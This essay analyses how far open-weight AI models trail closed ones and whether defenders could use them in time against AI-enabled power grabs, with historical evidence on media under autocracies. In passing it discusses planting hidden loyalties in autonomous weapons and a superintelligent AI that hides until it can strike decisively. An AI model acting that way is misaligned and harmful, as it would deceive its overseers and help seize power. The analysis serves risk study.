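Open models could stay four months behind and still lose ground, because a faster leader makes more progress in four months. This may already be happening, since independent researchers estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The lag could also lengthen, depending mostly on how much open developers can still copy. The lag between public models has not clearly grown so far, but much of the evidence of faster progress comes from models that Anthropic has not released.

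### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Epoch AI tests how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose at a steady pace, that lag put open models about 36 percentage points behind. Had scores risen half as fast, the same lag would have put them about 18 points behind.

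To see what faster research would do, count progress in months at the leader's present speed. Suppose that the leader becomes *k* times faster and that open models still match each of its models after *L* months. Once this has gone on for *L* months, the gap in capability is

*G* = *kL*.

If AI progress becomes three times as fast as today (*k* = 3) and open models still lag by four months (*L* = 4), they are behind by 12 months of progress at today's pace.

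The gap takes four months to widen to 12 months of progress. At first, open developers are matching models that the leader built at its old speed, so they make one month of progress each month while the leader makes three. After four months, they start matching models that the leader built after it sped up, so they also make three months of progress each month and the gap stays at 12.

If open developers keep their old pace instead, the gap goes on widening by *k* − 1 months every month. After *t* months it is

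*G* = *L* + (*k* − 1)*t*.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the lag stays at four months | Gap if open developers keep their old pace | Calendar lag at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 28 | 9.3 |

The lag figures are identical for the first four months, so nobody could tell from them during that time whether open developers would keep up. A lag of 9.3 months is also a larger gap than it sounds, equal to 28 months of progress at today's pace.

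Faster research can also help defenders. Suppose an auditor needs a model 12 months of progress ahead of today's best closed one, and open models lag closed ones by four months. Without acceleration, an open model reaches that level in 16 months. If the leading developer triples its speed and the lag stays at four months, an open model gets there in eight. The auditor is worse off only if the people she is auditing use the stronger models to hide things better.

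### Copying a leader that speeds up

Open developers do their own research and also learn from the leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates these two sources of progress. He models rival countries deciding whether to pause AI development, but the equations could describe any leader and follower. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is its gap to the leader, and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the follower speeds up.

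If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. This takes longer than the original lag suggests, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If diffusion is half as fast, it needs almost 15.

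Leading developers are unlikely to stop, so a second result matters more for open models. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at

(*v* − *a*) / *δ*.

Suppose that open developers are four months behind and that each month they gain 0.2 months of progress from their own research and 0.8 from copying, roughly Gan's proportions. Copying then closes a fifth of the gap each month. If the leader triples its speed, the gap grows toward (3 − 0.2)/0.2, or 14 months of today's progress, and nearly reaches it within a year. At the leader's new speed, that is a lag of 4.7 calendar months, up from 4. If open developers' own research also triples in speed, the gap settles at 12 months of today's progress and the lag stays at 4 months.

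Open developers would therefore keep their old pace only if copying became much harder. If the gap were 28 months and copying still gave them 0.8 months of progress a month, it would close less than 3% of the gap each month, compared with 20% at the start. Even if copying lost only half its effectiveness when the leader sped up, the gap would reach about 21 months after a year and eventually settle at 28.

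Gan's numbers are illustrative. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and derived the share of diffusion from them, but nobody has measured that share. The assumption that a follower closes a fixed share of any gap, however wide, is also doubtful, because a leader far ahead may use methods that followers can't see or afford.

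### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI has sped up the writing of code. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase by June 2026, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But code is only one part of research, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck, so eight times as much code did not mean research was eight times as fast.

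Anthropic's safety policy contains a more useful test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when two things hold. It must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

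Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, examine the question for 11 weeks. METR's researchers saw internal test scores, employee surveys, and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

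Employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the employees greatly overestimated how much AI helped or other parts of the work limited progress.

The doubling is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike many real jobs. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

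Even so, Anthropic's own position has changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks that Anthropic has crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and together they mean that the "not yet" from August is out of date.

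Faster progress might still fade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the acceleration would sustain itself, so that better AI would keep speeding up research even if a company added no more staff or chips. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return on research effort, *e* is the extra research effort that one more point on Epoch's index brings, and *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They put *c* at about 6.5 and *r* at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. So *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

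They then estimated *e* from Claude. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list several that might appear, including shortages of good data and of chips for experiments, and diminishing returns as AI uses up the easy improvements.

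They also expect acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. If so, open models could fall behind faster at hacking than at drafting petitions, because nobody can automatically score thousands of draft petitions.

### What keeps open developers close

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes that knowledge leaks between AI companies through shared science, reused software, a common labour market and access to the same models. He gives each laboratory a number that compares how much its AI improvements help later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Improvements amplify themselves when the number is above one. If two laboratories each got 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from each other's (invented figures), neither would reach one alone, but together they would reach 1.1. The sharing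 that keeps followers close can therefore also speed up the whole field.

Open developers have been good at using this knowledge. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says they have plenty of talent and enough computing power to keep up on established benchmarks. The author was surprised that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

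One reason may be that copying takes much less experimenting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A developer who learns which experiments worked can skip many of those that failed.

Open developers can also train on the outputs of closed models, which is called distillation. Interconnects argues that this helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea", and that a crackdown on it would not decide the race. Open developers can use AI for their own research too, including closed models that anyone can pay for. When a company releases a stronger research assistant, its competitors can use it too, unless the company refuses to serve them.

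### What could let the leaders pull away

Unreleased models weaken several of these channels. According to The Indian Express, METR's researchers learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Nobody outside the company could distil them or use them as research assistants. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

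Anthropic is also withholding methods. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details might give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The reason may be sincere, but the secrecy would also protect Anthropic's lead. Employees who leave still take ideas with them, but they can't take the internal models that now do much of the work.

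Computing power may matter more as AI takes over research. Until recently, chips mainly ran experiments and training, but now they also run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company with ten times as many chips could have ten times as many AI researchers and more room for experiments. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader halts, even without copying anything.

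Developers need money to buy chips, and closed models still earn most of the revenue. The Interconnects author expects Chinese open developers to be the first to have trouble getting funding, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. He also thinks closed developers will learn more from customers who use their agents for real work, and expects the American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. These forecasts assume that open developers keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, open models would fall another month behind every month.

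The evidence so far fits a roughly constant public lag better than a rapidly growing one. Epoch's average gap was eight points in early 2026, up from seven. If the public frontier had doubled its speed while the lag stayed the same, the gap should have approached 14. But these figures are weak evidence about insiders, who may have had Mythos-level ability up to 262 days before an open model matched it. At 1.9 times the old speed, that lead would equal about 16 months of earlier progress.

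Someone worried about the people inside a leading laboratory should therefore expect their lead over open models to be longer than the public lag, and each month of it to give them a greater advantage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical lead could become a large difference in power. They also warn that rapid change might temporarily give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions.

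## In which kinds of power grab would open models arrive in time?

Open models would probably arrive in time to counter a company that takes years to entrench itself, and most elected leaders who remove checks step by step. They would usually arrive too late to counter a coup or an emergency seizure of power that starts within a few months of the leader getting a decisive AI capability. A court or newsroom that already runs an open model could have a comparable tool in use about 11 months after the leader does. An institution starting from nothing and moving as slowly as the US House of Representatives would need about three years.

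### The four durations

Suppose that a general, a president or the head of an AI company gets an AI capability that could decide a power grab, and that nobody else has it. Count the months from that day. The defenders have a comparable tool in use before the power grab hardens if

*L* + *A* < *s* + *C*.

Here *L* is the lag, *A* the adoption time, *s* the time the leader waits before starting and *C* the consolidation time.

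Open models trail public closed ones by four to six months in general ability and by eight to ten months on harder or unfamiliar work. Insiders at the developer may have a model about four months before the public does, though that figure depends on a guess about when one model finished training. *L* therefore ranges from four months, for a leader who gets the closed model on release day, to about 14 months, for insiders with a demanding task. A reasonable middle value is ten months, the sum of a six-month public lag and the four-month head start.

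For *A*, the slow case is the House, which took 27 months. An institution that already runs an open model might replace it within a month, but this is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how long such a swap takes in a court or parliament.

*C* varies most. Officers usually decide a coup's outcome within a week. Emergency seizures have taken from about two weeks in Peru, where the army ignored the president sworn in by the dissolved Congress, to a year in Tunisia under Kais Saied. Viktor Orbán changed Hungary's constitution, election law and constitutional court within 20 months of winning office, while comparable damage in Turkey and India took about ten years. Facebook took about five years to pass its main rival, and Google took about 11 years to reach 80% of American searches.

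History offers no values for *s*, because there is no known case of someone using a decisive lead in AI to take power. Rearranging the inequality gives the shortest wait that would leave the defenders enough time:

*s* > *L* + *A* − *C*.

The waits for a ten-month lag are as follows. "None" means the defenders would be ready in time even if the leader started on the first day.

| Kind of power grab | Consolidation time *C* | Shortest wait if defenders already run an open model (*A* = 1 month, a guess) | Shortest wait if they start from nothing (*A* = 27 months) |
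|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Hours to a week (a guess) | About 11 months | About 37 months |
| Emergency seizure | Two weeks to a year | None to 10.5 months | 25 to 36.5 months |
| Gradual erosion from office | 20 months to ten years | None | None to 17 months |
| Corporate entrenchment | Five to 11 years (a guess from two companies) | None | None |

A four-month lag would shorten every wait by up to six months, and a 14-month lag would lengthen the waits by up to four. Neither changes the overall pattern. Preparation has a larger effect, shortening the wait for a coup by 26 months.

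Some leaders don't fit their row. El Salvador's new legislature removed the constitutional judges on its first day, so a court hoping to defend itself with an open model would have had no more time than in a coup. Orbán took 20 months, which would have been too fast for an institution starting from nothing unless he had waited 17 months, but prepared defenders would have had nine months to spare.

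For companies, *A* is the time customers need to move to an open model. Business Standard reports Mozilla's estimate that 57% of large enterprises use open models and 73% use closed ones (*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). If a company took five years to entrench itself, customers who needed 27 months would still be ready almost two years earlier, though they might not use an open model.

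### A seizure after one month, and one after 18

Suppose a president has sole use of a closed model that can plan an emergency seizure of power better than any human adviser. The seizure becomes hard to reverse after two months, roughly as long as Hitler needed to take law-making power from the German parliament. The opposition's lawyers already run an older open model. An open model that matches the president's appears in month 10, and the lawyers have it working in month 11.

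If the president declares the emergency in month 1, it becomes entrenched in month 3, eight months before the lawyers have the open model running. Even if an open model caught up after only four months and the lawyers installed it the same day, they would still be a month late.

If the leader declares the emergency in month 18, it takes hold in month 20. The lawyers will have had the model for seven months when he declares it and for nine months when it takes hold. They could have used that time to test the model on old emergency decrees and prepare court challenges to the decrees they expected.

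A parliament that had never used AI would be ready in month 37, which is 34 months too late in the first case and 17 months too late in the second. The president's delay helps only institutions that can use the extra time.

### What the leader gives up by waiting

In the second example, a newspaper could download a model in month 10 that is as capable as the one only the president could use at the beginning. Against the prepared lawyers, he has to start before month 9 if he wants the emergency to take hold before they are ready. It is hard to predict when open models will catch up because their lag varies. Among the open models that Raschka compared, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the public frontier at its release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

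A plotter whose lead is expiring has a reason to hurry, but some plots can't be rushed. An army needs years to buy autonomous weapons, and someone who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in them has to wait until the army uses them widely. The longer the preparation, the more likely others are to have the capability the plotter started with by the time the plotter acts. A plotter who needs only legal drafts and propaganda can start much earlier.

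His own AI also improves while he waits. In month 18, the lawyers have a model that matches the one he had in month 7, and he may have one that is new that month. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so an 11-month lag is a gap of about 13 points, well over the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Waiting longer doesn't close this gap. If the leader's models were improving at nearly twice their old speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be nearly twice as large.

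The same pattern holds for public models. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and the best open model scored 337.

Whether waiting weakens the leader depends on what his plot requires. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes fixed capabilities, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, from being at the frontier. She argues that once somebody has reached a fixed level, matching it rapidly becomes cheaper. Mozilla's figures for running models fit this. Performance like GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now.

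Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals, but the distinction also applies to power grabs. If a plot depends on finding certain flaws in a ministry's software, the advantage lasts only until defenders with an equal model find and fix the same flaws. If it depends on planning better than the opposition at every step, the leader can keep his advantage for as long as he has newer models. The inequality describes the first situation. In the second, the defenders never catch up and can only hope that an 11-month-old model is good enough.

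### The same months as a warning

People who worry mainly about criminals see the lag as useful time. They expect the companies with closed models to prepare during it, and the danger to come when everyone else can download the same abilities. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that if closed models are safe and open ones dangerous, the closed AIs will have about six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. The UK's AISI calls the gap in hacking ability "a preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act. Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

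Anthropic recently used a lead in this way. On 30 November 2026 it published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers had expected to withstand even quantum computers. It found the attack with "unreleased Claude models", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The attack poses no practical threat because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government, and a group of researchers advised designing systems so that one encryption scheme can quickly replace another.

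This was a responsible use of a lead, but Anthropic knew about the attack first and decided whom to tell. If the danger had been a government planning to spy on its opponents, early notice would have gone to the wrong people.

Defenders may also run out of time even if they have months to prepare. If they need *D* months to repair the weaknesses that a new closed model exposes, they are safe only if *D* is shorter than the public lag. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new frontier models sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair. Lawfare adds that system administrators have to install the fixes while keeping their services running. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

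Publishing a fix can even help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

Epoch put the open model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Uren (2026) had been too pessimistic in June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap, which would leave no warning period. But six to seven months is still a short time for a hospital or ministry to replace old equipment.

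Alexander's own account of politics suggests that people would waste much of the time anyway. He thinks the public resents paying to prevent a disaster, then demands action after the first one, often too much of it. He can accept this for criminal hacking because he expects early attacks to be small enough to survive and alarming enough to provoke a response. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that hides until it can strike decisively. The same exception applies to a careful coup plotter, who also gives no small warning first. Gradual erosion is more like hacking, because a leader who packs one court gives opponents a reason to protect the next institution.

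A longer lag gives the hospital more time to prepare but delays the lawyers. Suppose the hospital needs a year (an invented figure) to replace its vulnerable equipment. With a public lag of six months, it would be exposed for half a year. A one-year lag would protect it, but the lawyers in the earlier examples would then be ready in month 17 instead of month 11, and the president could start any time before month 15 and still beat them.

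Better forecasts of which capabilities are coming can give defenders more time without giving the leader a longer monopoly. Toner proposes them as a way to extend the buffer, along with modest delays before dangerous capabilities become widely available. Delays lengthen the lag, whereas forecasts let defenders start preparing earlier, which helps the hospital and may also help a parliament that is deciding what its army should be allowed to buy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally that society should build up its capacity to adapt, which the paper calls resilience, as well as trying to control what AI systems can do. Toner doubts that the buffer would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

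### When defenders need less than the leader's model, or more

The president in the example needs a frontier model to plan his seizure of power, but the lawyers opposing him may need only a model that can read his decrees, compare them with the constitution and draft a petition overnight. If the open model they already run can do this, *L* and *A* are both close to zero and the lawyers are ready on the first day, even if he starts in month 1. The table's waits are therefore too long for any task that older open models can already do, which probably includes much routine legal and journalistic work. The waits are more realistic for finding deception or hacking that a stronger model has helped to hide.

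In other cases, a matching model isn't enough, because someone with more chips can get much more work out of the same weights. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so a newspaper that could afford eight could run one copy, while a government with 10,000 (an invented number) could run up to 1,250. The government could read every citizen's messages while the newspaper was still working through one ministry's contracts.

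The defenders also need evidence to examine and someone to act on what they find. In Seoul, no model could have replaced the soldiers' restraint or the assembly's power to end martial law.

The coup row counts time only from the plotters' first visible move. Including two years of hidden preparation would shorten the waits in the table, but it wouldn't help defenders who didn't know about the preparation.

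## Does a technology that arrives after a takeover help those who resist it?

Communication tools that reached people under an entrenched regime have sometimes helped to end it, but rarely quickly or on their own. Poland's opposition printed underground newspapers for more than seven years after martial law began before the communists gave up power. West German television seems to have made young East Germans slightly more content with their government. Such tools helped most where opponents were already organised, the rulers were divided or unsure of their support, and people wanted what the tools offered.

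Open models that arrive too late to stop a power grab may still help its opponents, who can sometimes reverse it after it has taken hold. AI models are too new to have a track record of this, so the closest evidence comes from cassettes, newspapers, television, phones and social networks.

### Cassettes in Iran and newspapers in Poland

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had held nearly unchecked power since 1953, when a coup removed his prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. In 1964 the Shah exiled Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had led protests against him. Khomeini settled in Iraq and recorded sermons on cassettes. Travellers carried the tapes into Iran, where mosques and market traders copied and distributed them. After Khomeini moved to a village near Paris in October 1978, his aides played his messages over the telephone to helpers in Iran, who recorded and copied them. The secret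 police could confiscate individual tapes but had no transmitter to shut down, and the tapes also reached people who couldn't read.

Protests began in January 1978, after a newspaper insulted Khomeini, and strikes reached the oil fields that autumn. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral, and the government he had left behind collapsed. The revolution took 13 months and succeeded more than 25 years after the coup.

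Cassette recorders had been on sale since the 1960s, so the technology alone can't explain why the Shah fell in 1979. In their book on these "small media", Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi stress the religious networks that distributed the tapes and lent them authority. The Shah was also ill with cancer and wavered between repression and concessions, while striking oil workers cut off much of his income. Nobody can measure how much the tapes contributed. The revolution replaced one autocracy with another, because the clergy had the strongest organisation and soon suppressed their former allies.

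In Poland, the opposition was able to print almost as soon as General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. The authorities cut the telephone lines, interned thousands of activists and suspended Solidarity, a trade union with nearly ten million members. But Poles had been printing banned books and papers since 1976, and the authorities missed some of the printers, couriers and hidden duplicators. Solidarity activists launched a new weekly, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, in February 1982 and published it until 1989, often in tens of thousands of copies. Supporters abroad smuggled in equipment, some of it paid for with secret American money.

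The government still held on for years. Solidarity's underground leaders called a protest strike in November 1982, but it largely failed. The communists agreed to negotiate only after the strikes of 1988, when the economy was in trouble and Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send Soviet troops to keep them in power. In June 1989 they let Solidarity compete for 35% of the seats in the lower house and all the seats in a new Senate. Solidarity won all but one of those seats, and in August parliament chose a non-communist prime minister.

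The underground press probably mattered because it helped Solidarity survive until the government needed somebody to negotiate with. This is hard to prove, since there is no similar union without newspapers to compare it with. But the opposition had its new weekly after about two months and waited more than six years for a political opening. When the opening takes that long, a tool that arrives ten months late is nearly as useful as one that arrives four months late.

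### West German television in East Germany

East Germany allows a more careful test because West German television reached most of the country but not the Dresden district, which was too far from the transmitters and shielded by the terrain. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared areas with and without West German television using a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, most of them teenagers and young adults. An East German institute conducted the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell.

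Comparing viewers directly with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts instead. Among those who answered, 98% of respondents in the seven other districts watched West German television at least occasionally, against 32% in Dresden. Their basic estimate of television's effect, for people who watched only because they could receive it, is

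(*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (*W*₁ − *W*₀).

Here *S* is average support for the regime and *W* is the share of people who watched, with subscript 1 for the seven districts and 0 for Dresden. For how closely attached people felt to East Germany, rated on a four-point scale, the formula gave an effect of 0.22 points. Since *W*₁ − *W*₀ is about 0.66, average attachment must have been about 0.14 points higher in the seven districts than in Dresden.

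West German television therefore raised support for the regime. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' jobs and other characteristics, Kern and Hainmueller found that it raised three measures of support by 0.19 to 0.26 points, which they describe as an increase of 11% to 15%. They think people mainly watched it to escape a dull life. It raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some viewers off capitalism by showing crime and unemployment, but the evidence for that is weaker.

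Because all the variation comes from one district, anything unusual about Dresden that made its people less loyal would look like an effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller checked for this where they could, and found that Dresden resembled the other districts on 24 social and economic measures and that its voters had behaved much like voters elsewhere in the 1946 elections, before television arrived. The survey also covered a period when nobody expected a revolution, so it can't show what television did once protests began.

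East German counties with and without West German television were about equally likely to have protests between September 1989 and March 1990, according to the researchers' own summary of their study, Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). The study, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern's *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (2015), used police and secret-police records of 2,734 protests. The result held before and after the Wall fell, and when the researchers allowed for protests spreading between neighbouring counties. Many scholars had believed that the broadcasts helped the protesters. East German media first ignored the protests and later denounced them, while West German stations showed them to East German viewers, as The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) explains, so viewers could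 see that others were already marching.

Research on an earlier uprising, the East German revolt of June 1953, gave a similar result. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that towns with a stronger Western radio signal were more likely to join, although observers on both sides had blamed or credited the broadcasts for the revolt. Social ties seem to have spread it. Two other studies also suggest that organisation mattered. In 1989, places where activists had founded the opposition group Neues Forum early were more likely to take up the demand for reunification, according to *Diffuse Social Movement Organizations as Focal Points for Novel Demands under Repression* (2025). Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, argue that East Germany's political prisons even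 helped the opposition, because prisoners met other dissidents there and came out with the standing to lead.

Comparisons between places can miss an effect that the whole country shares. If a viewer in Leipzig phoned a cousin in Dresden about a march, television influenced both cities and the difference between them shrank. These studies are therefore good evidence that receiving the signal locally made little difference, but weaker evidence that the revolution would have happened the same way if no East German had been able to watch.

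### Phones, 3G and a Russian social network

Television sends messages one way. Phones and social networks also let people answer each other, and the evidence that they help protesters is stronger.

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied basic mobile phones in Africa, where many people had never had a landline. They compared small areas within the same countries from 1998 to 2012, matching maps of phone coverage to the locations of protests. Phone companies might have built towers first in cities, where protests are more common anyway, so Manacorda and Tesei also used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage but has no obvious direct effect on politics.

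*Liberation Technology*, a research summary published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that mobile phones increased protests only during economic downturns. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger in non-democratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media. About half of the effect came from people with phones reacting more to bad economic news, and about half from their reacting more when their neighbours protested.

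Mobile internet lowered approval of governments on average, according to *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), which combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G networks between 2008 and 2017. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored traditional media. A ruler who controls the newspapers but leaves the internet open is therefore more vulnerable to this effect than one who controls both. In Europe, incumbents lost votes as 3G spread, but only populist opposition parties gained. So a new technology that weakens a government may not help the people most concerned with checks and balances.

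The closest study of a single network comes from Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the protests of December 2011, when Russians in many cities accused the government of rigging a parliamentary election. It tests whether protests were more likely in cities where more people used VK, the country's most popular social network. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 after studying in St Petersburg, and its first users were his fellow students, so it spread faster in the home towns of students who happened to attend when he did. The paper uses the number of these students from each city to isolate the effect of VK, while controlling for the number who attended a few years earlier or later.

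In the original results, a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In a 2023 *Online Corrigendum*, Enikolopov and colleagues reported that the coordinates of 58 of their 625 cities were wrong. With the right coordinates, the cities' distances to Moscow and to St Petersburg were almost perfectly correlated, and the analysis no longer showed a link between student numbers and VK use. Replacing straight-line distances with driving distances restored the link. The estimated effects are now about 4.3 percentage points and 18%.

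Driving distances are a sensible choice, since few students could fly home, and using only one of the two distances also restores most of the link. But the researchers chose this fix after the original version had failed. The estimate of the first effect is also imprecise, with a range of 1.6 to 11.6 points. VK probably increased protests, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

VK seems to have increased protest mainly by helping people coordinate, not by turning them against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party more votes, and weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say that they would protest. Yet they protested more after the fraud. The effect was larger in big cities and appeared only above a certain number of users. In large cities, protests were less common when users were split between VK and Facebook, even though information about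 the fraud circulated on both networks. The protests did not remove anyone from power, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012.

Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found a similar pattern on a larger scale in their 2019 book *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies*. They used traffic data to measure internet use in the cities of more than 60 autocracies. Fewer protests started in cities with more internet use, which they attribute to the censorship and surveillance that governments can build into the network. But once a protest had started, internet use helped it continue and spread. A network therefore seems to help the opposition mainly in the weeks after a shock.

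### Free access that few students used

These studies measure technologies that people had chosen to adopt. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of giving people a forbidden tool. From 2015 to 2017, they studied about 1,400 university students in Beijing and gave two-thirds of them 18 months of free access to software for getting around internet censorship.

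Fewer than 5% of the students who got the software without encouragement used it to read foreign news. The researchers also encouraged some students for four months, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small rewards. Their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost none to 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about half wanted to pay for the software when the experiment ended.

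New exposure to the uncensored internet made students 42% more likely to know about the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, lowered their reported trust in the government by 21% and made them 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. The increase in plans to study abroad is discouraging for resistance, because people who leave a country can do less to change it.

The news did not spread far either. If a student had read about a sensitive event, a roommate who read no foreign news was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose five students in a hundred read foreign news and each lives with three who do not (an invented figure). About two more of the 15 roommates would then know about the event. Chen and Yang fitted a simple model to their results and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many people got free access.

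The experiment covered students at elite institutions in a stable period, so it doesn't show what people would do in a crisis. But it identifies an easy remedy for low interest. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association.

### Shutdowns and surveillance

Governments have learned to counter these tools, most bluntly by shutting down the internet. The Egyptian government did so on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, and restored access five days later. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

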